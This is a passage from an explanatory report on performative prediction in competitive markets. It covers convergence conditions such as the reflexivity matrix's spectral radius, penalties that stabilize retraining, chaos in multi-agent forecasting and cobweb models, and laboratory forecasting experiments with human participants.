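Like the single seller, each retraining firm charges more than the price that would maximize its own profit. But some of the customers it loses go to the rival, so each firm's overpricing benefits the other. The firms earn more at the Nash equilibrium when s is 0.5 and more at the stable equilibrium when s is 0.8, although either firm could still gain at the stable equilibrium by cutting its price alone.

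### Uber and Lyft in Boston

Narang and colleagues compared the two equilibria in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft rides from eleven locations in Boston. They sorted the rides into five-dollar price bins and reported results for the $10 bin. Each of two simulated platforms chose how far to move its price from $10 at each location. Base demand came from the ride records. The researchers assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%, and that a higher price at one platform raises demand at the other.

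Narang and colleagues then divided the platforms' combined payoff (revenue less a small penalty on price changes) at each equilibrium by the highest combined payoff possible. The ratio was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable one, so the platforms lost about 10% and 17% of the possible payoff, respectively. They call the ratios fairly close and leave open how the two equilibria compare in general. The two-seller example shows that the stable equilibrium can also have the higher combined payoff.

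In further runs, some platforms ignored part of the feedback. If at least one platform accounted for the effect of its own prices but not of its rival's prices, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. If one platform ignored every effect of prices on demand, it set its prices as if raising them would lose it no customers, and its better-informed rival earned more than at the Nash equilibrium.

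Only the base demand in this experiment came from Boston. The researchers assumed the response to prices, including its linear form, and all the differences between the equilibria depend on that response. The figures therefore illustrate the theory but do not measure how much Uber or Lyft loses by retraining.

### A condition for convergence

For a single firm, retraining converges if εβ/μ is below one, where ε is sensitivity, β is smoothness and μ is curvature. Narang and colleagues found that with n firms it converges if

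√[(ε₁β₁/μ₁)² + … + (εₙβₙ/μₙ)²] < 1.

Here εᵢ is how far firm i's data can move per unit change in the whole set of models. If the condition holds, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

The proof applies the one-firm argument to each firm and then combines the bounds. If two sets of models a distance d apart are each deployed, firm i's data differ by at most εᵢd, so the models it fits next differ by at most (εᵢβᵢ/μᵢ)d. The distance between the two new sets of models is the square root of the sum of these squared differences, which is at most d times the left side of the condition. When the left side is below one, retraining converges for the same reason as with one firm. In the two-seller example, the left side is 0.79 when s is 0.5 and 0.91 when s is 0.8, so retraining converges in both cases.

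Narang and colleagues could guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium only under stronger conditions, including that the left side be below one half. Each firm must also learn how its own model shifts its data to find that equilibrium. To make its squared error ten times smaller, a firm needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds if it observes only its losses, but roughly ten times as many if it knows its own effect on the data. Firms can estimate that effect by adding noise to the models they deploy.

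### The reflexivity matrix

The condition of Narang and colleagues uses one number per firm, which measures how strongly the firm's data respond to the market as a whole, so it leaves out which firms affect which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) adds this information with a table called the reflexivity matrix, Γ. Each row corresponds to a firm being affected, and each column to a firm causing the effect.

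Let aᵢⱼ be the most that the slope of firm i's expected loss can change per unit change in firm j's model, and let μᵢ be firm i's curvature. The entry in row i and column j is Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ. It bounds how far firm i's best response, the model it would fit next, can move per unit change in firm j's deployed model. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ bounds firm i's effect on itself and is the only entry when there is one firm.

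The bound follows from the one-firm argument. When firm i fits its best model to the data from one set of deployed models, the slope of its loss at that model is zero. On the data from a second set, the slope at the same model is at most the sum over all firms j of aᵢⱼ times the distance between firm j's models in the two sets. Firm i's best model for the second data is therefore no further from its best model for the first than that sum divided by μᵢ.

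The distances between the two sets of models form a list with one entry per firm. After a round of retraining, the new distances are no larger than Γ times the old list, and after t rounds they are no larger than Γ^t times the original list. The long-run growth factor per round of this repeated multiplication is the spectral radius of Γ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the spectral radius is below one, the bound shrinks to zero, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining converges to it from any start. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this by measuring each firm's distance on its own scale, chosen so that the largest rescaled distance shrinks every round.

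The matrix test can pass markets that the older test fails. Suppose three firms form a ring in which firm 1 affects only firm 2, firm 2 affects only firm 3, and firm 3 affects only firm 1, each with strength 0.8. If firm 1's model moves by 10, firm 2's moves by 8 in the next round, then firm 3's by 6.4, and then firm 1's by 5.12. The disturbance shrinks by a fifth each round, and the spectral radius is 0.8. The older test gives 0.8 × √3, or 1.39, and fails. It assumes that a single change in the market could affect all three firms at full strength, but the change that most affects firm 2 is entirely in firm 1's model and doesn't affect firm 3's data. The gap between the tests grows with the size of the ring. With a hundred firms, the older test requires a strength below 0.1, although any strength below 1 is enough for convergence. When losses are quadratic and each firm's data are a fixed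 linear function of the models, the matrix test is never stricter than the older one.

The spectral radius describes only the long run. Suppose firm 2 responds only to its own last model, with strength 0.5, while firm 1 responds to its own with strength 0.5 and to firm 2's with strength 5. The spectral radius is 0.5, so the market is certain to settle. Yet if firm 2's model moves by 1, firm 1's model is displaced by 5, 5, 3.75 and 2.5 over the next four rounds. Someone who watched only the first of these rounds would see a fivefold amplification and none of the later decline.

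### When one more firm enters

Suppose n firms all forecast the same average price, and each unit added to any one forecast raises the price by 0.12:

y = 10 + 0.12(θ₁ + … + θₙ) + noise.

Each firm retrains by setting its next forecast to the last average price. Every entry of Γ is then 0.12, and the spectral radius is 0.12n.

| Firms | Spectral radius | Price at which the market settles | Rounds to remove 99.9% of the initial gap |
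|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 11.36 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 19.23 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 250 | 170 |
| 9 | 1.08 | does not settle | – |

Starting from 0, nine firms forecast 10, then 20.8, 32.5 and 45.1, and their forecasts keep rising without limit. The first eight firms use the same method as before the ninth arrived, and each would still measure its own influence on the price as 0.12, far below one. With eight firms, the market settles in theory, but this would take about 14 years if the firms retrained monthly. In this case, the older test gives the same numbers as the matrix because one change affects every firm's data at once.

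The outcome is different if firms share a fixed amount of influence. Suppose raising every forecast by one unit moves the price by 0.9, however many firms there are. Then each of n firms has an influence of 0.9/n, and the spectral radius is 0.9 for any n. The number of firms therefore matters only if entry adds to the total influence of forecasts on the price. A new fund that brings its own money to a trading strategy increases that total, while a new navigation app that takes drivers from existing apps leaves the total about the same.

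### Above the threshold

Plain retraining fails in the nine-firm market, but a more sophisticated method might succeed. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that no method can succeed in every market whose spectral radius is above one. For any spectral radius above one and up to two, they constructed markets in which every learner does badly for a limited time.

The nine-firm market is an example, because its matrix has the form they used. Suppose the constant in the price equation changes from 10 to either +1 or −1, nobody knows which, and each firm sees the price through its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 30. The forecast that comes true on average is −12.5 if the constant is +1, and +12.5 if it is −1. The firms must work out which case they are in from noisy data. For the first six rounds, even an observer who saw all nine firms' data would guess wrong more than a third of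 the time. Whenever the forecasts are nearer the wrong answer, the firms lose at least a fixed amount that round. Their expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method they use.

The proof covers only about 1/(2δ) rounds, where δ is the amount by which the spectral radius exceeds one, and it requires noise of a particular size. With less noise or more time, the nine firms could work out the constant and go straight to the right forecast. Mahrous and Di Pietro say they have not shown that every market above the threshold is unlearnable, and they leave open which ones are.

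A market can also fail the test and settle under plain retraining. The entries of Γ are upper limits that must hold for every model a firm might deploy, including extreme ones it never will. They are also never negative, so opposing effects can't cancel. Take two firms that forecast the same price, where one firm's forecast pushes it up and the other's pushes it down:

y = 10 + 0.6θ − 0.6φ + noise.

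All four entries of Γ are 0.6, so its spectral radius is 1.2. This proof does not guarantee convergence when the spectral radius is above one, but the average price still settles here. After one round, both firms have set their forecasts to the same last price, so the two effects cancel and the average price is 10 from then on.

### Paying to stay near a reference model

Firms that fail the test can restore the guarantee by making themselves less responsive. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that each firm add to its loss a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between its new model and a fixed reference model. The penalty raises the loss's curvature from μᵢ to μᵢ + λ, which divides every entry in the firm's row of Γ by a larger number.

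In the nine-firm market with the constant back at 10, μ is 1 if each firm's loss is half the squared error. A penalty with λ = 0.2 then reduces each entry from 0.12 to 0.1 and the spectral radius from 1.08 to 0.9. If the reference forecast is 10, the firms now converge to a forecast of 100. The average price there is 118, so every firm's forecast is 18 too low, and the penalty stops retraining from closing the gap. Without the penalty, the only forecast that comes true in this market is −125, so the penalty creates a different equilibrium rather than helping the firms reach the old one.

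One firm can also stabilize this market alone. If it sets λ = 3, the entries in its row shrink to 0.03 and the spectral radius is 0.99. Only that firm then loses accuracy, while its eight rivals keep fitting the data freely. With ten firms, one firm can't stabilize the market alone, because the other nine already have a spectral radius of 1.08 among themselves.

To choose the penalty λ, a firm must know how sensitive its data are to the firms' models. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) gives a method for measuring this sensitivity as the firms retrain. After each round, a firm calculates how much the slope of its loss differs between the new data and the previous data, and divides that difference by the distance that all the firms' models moved. It keeps the largest ratio seen so far. Retraining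 converges if the curvature exceeds the square root of the sum of the firms' squared ratios, or twice that root when the firms have only finite samples. The algorithm raises λ until the curvature is 2.1 times the root.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on the Boston ride data, with an S-shaped response to prices instead of the linear one. When demand was least sensitive to prices, the two platforms earned a total of $228,348, compared with $207,515 under plain retraining. When it was most sensitive, they earned $214,854, compared with $49,624. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to prices being about 5% lower. The penalty moved the equilibrium here too, but in a direction that raised earnings. It would also raise earnings for the single seller in the pricing example, whose retrained price was also too high.

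The method is somewhat less general than the word "arbitrary" in their title suggests. If the data jump when a model changes slightly, no finite ratio bounds the response. Each firm also has to know its rivals' ratios and how far their models moved. Competitors have little reason to reveal this information, and antitrust authorities might not want them to share it.

### If the data can jump

Jumps are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. In Farina and Perdomo's example, public schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that point, so a tiny change in the model can change the outcomes of everyone near the cutoff. This makes the sensitivity infinite, so none of the tests above applies.

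*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a random mixture of models to be stable, rather than a single model. A learning method has *no regret* if, over a long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight on the same data. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes has this property. The paper proves that if a firm learns this way and then picks at random among all the models it has deployed, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on average on the data the mixture produces. The proof places no limit on how the data respond to the models.

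In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. A firm that retrains on only the latest outcome never settles. If it instead forecasts the average of all outcomes so far, then after a first forecast of 0 it predicts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. The outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0, but in hindsight the firm has no reason to prefer any other forecast.

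The result extends to many firms with essentially the same proof, but it is weaker than it seems. The stable object is a mixture over the market's joint history. To reproduce it, the firms would all have to draw the same past round and redeploy the models they had then. If each drew its own round, they would create combinations of models that had never occurred in the market. The result guarantees that no firm, looking back over the whole history, could have done better with one fixed model, but prices may keep moving.

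The mixture may also take many deployments to build. This can matter more than data, since a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. For a single learner, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method in which the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired accuracy, rather than as a power of the accuracy, as in earlier methods. The paper also shows that when εβ/μ is at most one, the firm can average the models in the mixture into a single stable model. This works even when εβ/μ equals one, where plain retraining may not converge.

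Above the threshold of one, finding a single stable model can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem they think is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The difficulty begins just above the threshold if the firm wants high accuracy. It remains even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model, if each parameter must stay within a range, such as 0 to 1.

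Anagnostides and colleagues state this result for one learner with many parameters, but the squared-error case applies directly to many firms. In that case, if each parameter has its own range, the best value of one doesn't depend on the others once the data are fixed, so the problem is the same as one in which many firms each choose a single number. Even someone who knew exactly how the firms affected one another might be unable to compute where a large market could settle. They also warn against avoiding the problem by increasing the penalty, because a larger penalty can eliminate the equilibria that made the problem worth solving.

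### What the proofs assume

The convergence proofs assume that each firm finds its exact best response, as if it had unlimited data. Mahrous and Di Pietro allowed for an error in each round. They found that the models end up no farther from equilibrium than the largest possible error in a round divided by one minus the contraction factor. In the eight-firm market, where the factor is 0.96, that distance can be 25 times the largest error. A market near the threshold may therefore pass the test and still end up far from equilibrium.

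The proofs also assume that all firms retrain at the same moment. This assumption matters less, because the rescaled distances in Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof still shrink if the firms take turns, as long as each keeps retraining on current data. The size of each firm's step can matter a great deal, especially when higher forecasts lower the outcome.

The assumption that each firm's loss is curved, with a single best model for any data, is harder to drop. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy it. The distribution map also leaves out the market's dependence on its past. For example, a customer who left after last year's price increase may not return when the price comes down. Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that depend on the whole history of models, but the matrix test has no such extension.

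Mahrous and Di Pietro also hold the matrix fixed. In real markets, firms enter and leave, switch to new kinds of models, and gain or lose customers, and any of these can change the matrix's entries during retraining. The market can also change for outside reasons, so the equilibrium may move before the firms reach it.

In a real market, nobody knows the matrix. Each entry describes how one firm's fit would change if another firm deployed a different model, but the firms' records cover only the models they did deploy. If two firms' models move together, one may have affected the other, or both may have responded to the same rise in fuel prices. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat estimating the entries as a causal inference problem. Nobody has yet tested whether estimated spectral radii predict which markets become unstable.

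## Mathematical results: when they oscillate, run away or become chaotic

The entries of the reflexivity matrix measure how strongly forecasts affect a market, but not in which direction. Mahrous and Di Pietro's test therefore gives the nine-firm market a spectral radius of 1.08 whether each forecast raises the price or lowers it. Plain retraining fails in both cases, but in different ways, and a remedy that works in one case can be useless in the other.

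### Sign and step size

Nine firms again forecast the same average price,

y = 10 + c(θ₁ + … + θ₉) + noise,

and retrain on the last average price as before. Let c be −0.12, so that each forecast now lowers the price. If all nine firms forecast θ, the average price is 10 − 1.08θ, and the forecast that comes true is 10/2.08, or 4.81. Starting from 0, the firms forecast 10, −0.8, 10.86, −1.73 and 11.87. Each round multiplies their common error by −1.08, so the forecasts swing ever wider.

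Suppose each firm moves only a fraction η of the way to its newly fitted forecast. If the forecasts are too high by e, the price is 1.08e below 4.81, so forecast and price are 2.08e apart. Moving the forecasts a fraction η of the way to the price leaves an error of (1 − 2.08η)e. The error shrinks if η is below 0.96. If η is below 0.48, it shrinks without changing sign, and the swings disappear.

With c = +0.12, the forecast that comes true is −125. If the firms' forecasts are above it by e, the price is above it by 1.08e, so retraining moves the forecasts further away. Each retraining step multiplies the error by 1 + 0.08η, which is greater than one for every step size η.

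| Step size η | Error factor per round, c = −0.12 | Error factor per round, c = +0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.87 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.01 |

For any number of firms, let K be their combined influence, here n times c. The error factor is then 1 − η(1 − K). If K is negative, the market settles as long as the step η is below 2/(1 − K), a limit that falls as firms enter. With c = −0.12, the limit is 0.96 for nine firms and 0.15 for a hundred. With a step of 0.5, a market of 24 firms settles, but with 25 the swings never die out. If K is above one, the error grows however small the step is.

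Steps that shrink over time don't change this. A firm that forecasts the average of all past prices in effect uses steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the self-defeating market, the forecasts are 0, 10, 4.6, 4.74 and 4.78, and they soon settle. In the self-fulfilling market, they reach about 63 after 100 rounds and 101 after 1,000, and are still rising. This is consistent with Farina and Perdomo's result that no-regret learning is stable at any strength of feedback, because their theorem assumes bounded losses and the losses here have no bound. If forecasts were capped at 100, they would end up at 100 with an average price of 118, and no permitted forecast would do better.

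A penalty on the size of the predictions can stop a runaway that small steps only slow down. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a single learner predicting an outcome that is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and β times the prediction. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. If the learner adds δ times the squared prediction to its squared error, each round of retraining multiplies the error by β/(1 + δ), so a large enough δ makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

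If β is 2 and two videos would earn 3 and 6 minutes of viewing on quality alone, then without a penalty the predictions for the weaker video rise from 0 to 3, 9, 21 and beyond. With a penalty of δ = 4, the predictions settle at 1 and 2 minutes, while visitors actually watch for 5 and 10. The predictions are five times too low, but they rank the videos correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a firm that only has to choose which product to promote, but not for one that has to order stock. If the feedback is stronger for some items than for others, the penalty may not preserve even the ranking.

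### Taking turns

Below the spectral threshold, retraining settles whether the firms update together or in turn. Above it, taking turns can rescue a self-defeating market. To see why, consider the function

Φ = ½(θ₁² + … + θ₉²) + 0.06(θ₁ + … + θ₉)² − 10(θ₁ + … + θ₉).

The function's slope with respect to any one firm's forecast equals that forecast minus the current average price. Retraining therefore moves each firm downhill on the same function, although each firm is only trying to reduce its own error.

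If a firm's error is g, Φ falls by 0.44g² when that firm alone retrains. When all nine retrain at once from the same forecast, each firm's move would lower Φ on its own, but together they overshoot and Φ rises by 0.36g². Φ is bowl-shaped, with its minimum where every forecast is 4.81, so firms that take turns retraining end up there. If they start from forecasts of 0, the average price is 3.16 after each firm has retrained once and 4.89 after each has retrained twice.

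The firms can also retrain in groups. Any group can safely retrain together if its members' combined influence is below one in size, so eight of the nine could update at once as long as the ninth waited, although the market would settle slowly. Each group must use data collected after the previous group's update. If all nine firms retrain on different days of the month, each using last month's average price, the result is the same as if they had retrained simultaneously.

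With c = +0.12, the middle term of Φ becomes negative. Each firm's update still lowers Φ, but Φ no longer has a minimum because it keeps falling as all the forecasts rise together. If the firms start from 0 and update in turn, the price reaches 27.7 after one pass and keeps climbing.

### Piliouras and Yu's market

Real forecasts can't swing without limit. If the nine firms in the self-defeating market could only forecast between 0 and 10, simultaneous retraining would make their forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 forever. Limits that take effect gradually can produce much less regular behavior.

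Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied such a market. They were thinking of hedge funds that predict the same prices and move them by trading on their predictions. Each of n firms predicts an outcome y from a list of features x, such as economic statistics. A firm's model is a set of weights, one per feature, which cannot be negative and must sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted sum of the features. Firm i has an influence λᵢ, which might represent its capital, and the outcome is

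y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise,

where θⁱ is firm i's list of weights and θ⁰ is a fixed list that describes the outcome without any feedback. All the influences are positive, so the minus signs make the feedback self-defeating. Their sum, L, is the firms' collective influence.

This market has exactly one stable point unless one feature is an exact combination of the others. Piliouras and Yu proved that this point also minimizes the firms' total squared error. The only remaining question is whether the firms reach it.

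The firms update their weights by exponentiated gradient. Each round, a firm calculates the slope of its loss with respect to each weight, treating the data as fixed. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × slope), which shrinks weights that add to the error, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. This keeps every weight between 0 and 1, however large the error is.

Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed set of firms there is a step size η* below which the weights converge to the stable point. The theorem allows any number of features, different starting weights and different step sizes, as long as every feature starts with some weight and the ratio of the largest step to the smallest stays within a fixed limit. Two technical conditions rule out borderline cases. The proof uses a quadratic function much like Φ. When steps are small, the firms' path stays close to a smooth downhill path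 on this function, and the errors from finite steps shrink as the firms approach the minimum.

Their chaos theorem applies when there are two features that are not too strongly correlated and all firms use the same fixed step size. For any such step size, however small, there is a level of influence L* above which the market is chaotic. The influence may come from many small firms, a few large ones or even a single firm.

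The chaos in the theorem is *Li-Yorke chaos*, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. It means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together, but also keep separating by at least some fixed distance. If two such markets are nearly identical today, an observer can't conclude that they will stay that way.

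To prove this, Piliouras and Yu reduced the market to a single number, the weight p that every firm puts on the first of the two features. They showed that for large L there is a path on which p rises in one round but is below its starting value two rounds later. Such a path implies that some other path repeats every three rounds, and Li and Yorke had proved in 1975 that a cycle of this length implies chaos.

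### A worked simulation

Piliouras and Yu also simulated a case in which the features are independent, with variances of 3 and 7. The weight on the first feature then changes from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L).

The stable point is p = 0.7. Each round subtracts α(p − 0.7) from the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 0.7, a small error e in p is an error of about e/0.21 in the log-odds, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Subtracting αe and converting back to p leaves an error of about (1 − 0.21α)e. Nearby paths converge to the stable point only while α is below 9.52, because above that the error grows each round.

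At η = 0.05, α equals 1 + L, and the market becomes unstable when L reaches about 8.5. At L = 9, the weight ends up alternating between 0.57 and 0.83. Piliouras and Yu show chaos at L = 14. From their starting weight of 0.2, the next nine weights are 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.59. Neither the weights nor the squared error showed a regular pattern over the 100 rounds they ran.

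In these runs the firms knew the exact slope of their loss. Piliouras and Yu repeated the simulation with firms that estimated the slope each round from a sample of 10 or 100 data points. The settings that had converged still did, and the chaotic setting stayed chaotic, so neither outcome required the firms to know the slope exactly.

A firm that checked only its average weight would think it had found the stable point, because over a long run that average approaches exactly 0.7. The total change in the log-odds is −α times the sum of all the errors p − 0.7. The log-odds stay within a limited range, so the sum does too, and the average error approaches zero. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved this in *The route to chaos in routing games* for commuters who choose between two roads, a problem that leads to the same equation. The firm could tell from its squared error that it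 had not found the stable point, since at L = 9 that error is about 8% higher than it would be there.

Chotibut and colleagues attribute the instability to drivers acting in unison. Drivers on the crowded road all have the same reason to leave it, and when there are enough of them, they crowd the other road instead. If the two roads would carry equal traffic in equilibrium, heavy demand leads nearly all the drivers to switch together from one road to the other each day. Their average travel time can then be almost twice what it would be in equilibrium. If the equilibrium split is uneven, heavy enough demand always leads to chaos.

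### How far the chaos result reaches

The convergence and chaos theorems are compatible because the first holds for any given influence if the step size is small enough, while the second holds for any given step size if the influence is large enough. In the simulation, the stable point attracts nearby paths when η is below 0.476/(1 + L), so the firms could keep the market stable by taking smaller steps as L grew. However, they would have to know L, and a firm that made its own steps smaller would adapt more slowly to outside changes while its rivals kept the market unstable. Shrinking the steps on a fixed schedule may not be enough either, since Chotibut and colleagues showed that chaos can persist in the routing game under shrinking steps if the population keeps growing.

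Another limitation is that the theorem proves only Li-Yorke chaos, which means that erratic paths exist, not that a market is likely to follow one. Some equations are chaotic in this sense even though almost every starting point leads to a regular cycle. The simulation is better evidence that a market could behave erratically from an ordinary starting point, but it covers only a few combinations of L and η.

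The proof assumes that all firms begin with the same weights and use the same step size, so they behave like one large firm. Starting with the same weights matters less than it seems, because in the simulated market a firm whose weight is higher than its rivals' also gets a stronger push downward, so firms with a common step size drift together. Different step sizes are harder to handle, and the best evidence on them comes from a related model. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proved that chaos can arise in a large population made up of different types of learners, so diversity among firms doesn't rule it out.

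The restriction to two features may not be essential, since Chotibut and colleagues extended their routing results to any number of roads. The update rule matters more. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three rules that become identical as the steps shrink to zero: one from biology, one based on imitation, and the exponential weighting that Piliouras and Yu used. With finite steps, the rules could behave drastically differently even in very simple games. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, found that chaos in a two-resource congestion game can disappear if players discount what they learned earlier.

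Piliouras and Yu also assume that the outcome is linear in the firms' weights and that the features don't respond to the models. In their simulation θ⁰ is zero, so if the firms could put zero weight on both features, they would all predict 0 and the outcome would be pure noise with a variance of 1. Because the weights must sum to one, even the stable point has a mean squared error of about 474 at L = 14. Real firms would probably abandon models that did so badly. The simulation shows that large collective influence can make a simple learning rule chaotic, but not how much influence that would take in an actual market.

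### The cobweb market and costly forecasts

Economists had found another route to chaos 25 years earlier, in a model where producers do abandon forecasting methods that perform badly. It begins with the *cobweb market*, a standard account of cycles in the prices of hogs and corn. Farmers have to decide how much to produce one period before they sell, so supply depends on the price they expect. As Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets it out, consumers buy a − dp at price p, and farmers supply s times the expected price. If every farmer expects the last price to continue, then

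pₜ = (a − s pₜ₋₁)/d.

Each period multiplies the distance from the equilibrium price by −s/d. The price converges to equilibrium if s/d is below one. At s/d = 1.08, it alternates above and below equilibrium in swings that grow by 8% each period, the same behavior as nine self-defeating firms that retrain together. Farmers can't easily take turns, because the growing season makes them all decide at about the same time.

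*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) gives these farmers a choice. They can use the last price for free, or pay a cost C each period for a perfect forecast that accounts for what all the other farmers will do. After each period, they compare the profits from the two methods, and more farmers choose the one that did better. The *intensity of choice* measures how strongly they respond to a difference in profit. When it is zero, half the farmers use each method regardless of profit. When it is high, nearly all switch to whichever method just earned more.

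When prices are steady, the two methods give the same forecast, so few farmers pay for the perfect one. But if the market is unstable without the perfect forecast, prices begin to swing. The perfect forecast earns an extra (s/2)(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² before its cost, so farmers buy it once the price changes enough. Their better planning brings the price back to equilibrium, and they stop paying.

Hommes works through an example with d = 0.5, s = 1.35 and C = 1, where s/d is 2.7. The equilibrium becomes unstable when the intensity of choice passes about 0.77, because more than 68.5% of farmers then use the free forecast when prices are steady. The price begins to alternate between two values, and at higher intensities it becomes chaotic. At an intensity of 5, suppose the price starts 0.10 above equilibrium and nearly everyone uses the free forecast:

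| Period | Price minus equilibrium price | Share who buy the perfect forecast for the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.26 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 12% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 51% |

The market then stays calm for several periods while tiny errors grow again. How long the calm lasts depends on how close to equilibrium the last correction left the price. Brock and Hommes proved that for a substantial set of intensities, the market has a *strange attractor*, an intricately shaped set of states that attracts nearby paths and on which prices never repeat. Hommes's simulations suggest that almost every starting point leads there, so erratic prices should be the normal outcome in this model.

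The market would always settle if perfect forecasts were free. The instability comes from free riding, since farmers who pay for accuracy stabilize the price for everyone, and each would rather let the others pay. In Piliouras and Yu's model, firms never change methods, and chaos arises because their steps are too large for their collective influence. In both models, the feedback is self-defeating and pushes the market away from equilibrium, while something else limits how far it goes.

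A cheaper forecast than the perfect one can sometimes stabilize the market. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, added a third method, in which farmers move their last forecast part of the way toward the latest price. This is retraining with a step size below one. He found that the equilibrium can be stable if this method costs nothing and gives enough weight to past prices. In Hommes's example, if every farmer used this method, the equilibrium would be stable at any step size below 0.54.

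## Laboratory experiments with human forecasters

Whether a market settles depends partly on how its forecasters revise their forecasts. Mathematical models have to include an assumption about this, but experimenters can let people forecast however they like. In a *learning-to-forecast experiment*, paid participants only predict a price. A computer calculates how much producers or investors would buy or sell if they acted on those predictions, then uses a fixed rule to turn the result into a price. The experimenters therefore know exactly how the forecasts affect the price.

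### Two markets that differ only in sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, ran two kinds of market that were identical except for the sign of the feedback. Their earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), gives the details. In February 2003 they divided 78 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam, into 13 groups of six. Each group forecast one price for 50 rounds. In six groups the feedback was self-defeating,

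p = 60 − (20/21)(f − 60) + noise,

and in seven it was self-fulfilling,

p = 60 + (20/21)(f − 60) + noise,

where f is the average of the six forecasts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The self-defeating rule represents a cobweb market, with importers in place of farmers. The self-fulfilling rule represents investors who buy more of an asset when they expect its price to be high. A forecast of 60 comes true on average under both rules.

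Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but nobody else's. They could tell the direction of the feedback from a description of the market, but they did not know the formula. A perfect forecast earned €0.50. Pay fell with the square of the error, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing.

The combined influence of the forecasts, K, was therefore −0.95 or +0.95. If everyone had forecast the last price (full retraining), each round would have left 95% of the gap between the price and 60. Both markets would have settled equally slowly, with 61% of the gap remaining after ten rounds.

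People did much better than that when the feedback was self-defeating. The price swung widely for a few rounds, sometimes by more than 20, and then settled close to 60, in most groups before the tenth round. Under self-fulfilling feedback, the price drifted slowly above and below 60, and in most groups it had not clearly settled when the experiment ended. Heemeijer and colleagues tested whether the average price differed from 60 over many different stretches of rounds. They found a difference in 98.5% of the tests on self-fulfilling markets and in 7% of those on self-defeating ones.

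However, participants agreed with one another faster under self-fulfilling feedback, where the price they agreed on was wrong. *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis* (Hommes, 2011), a survey of these experiments, reports that forecasts came together within two or three rounds there, but took about ten under self-defeating feedback.

Heemeijer and colleagues also measured how much of the forecasting error the members of a group shared. If six people err independently, about a sixth of their total squared error comes from the group's average being wrong, and the rest from differences between their forecasts. The shared part averaged more than 60% of the total in both kinds of market, after the researchers removed rounds disrupted by a single wild forecast. Some shared error was unavoidable, because noise in the price makes all six forecasts miss together. Noise may account for most of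 it in the self-defeating markets, where forecasts stayed near 60.

### Why people agree on a trend

Suppose all six participants forecast 80. Under self-fulfilling feedback the price is about 79, so each is off by about 1 and earns 98% of the maximum. Under self-defeating feedback the price is about 41, and they all earn nothing. For any shared forecast, the error is 41 times as large in the self-defeating market. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) uses the phrase "almost self-fulfilling" for states like the first, in which the outcome nearly confirms a wrong belief.

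In the self-fulfilling market, one participant has little reason to break away from such a group. If the other five forecast 80, the sixth does best by forecasting 78.9. In the self-defeating market, the sixth's best forecast would be 46.3, on the other side of 60, so people can agree profitably only once the price is near 60. Early prices in that market fall alternately above and below 60, so their average is a good estimate of that level. Averaging works less well in the self-fulfilling market, where the price can stay on one side of 60 for many rounds.

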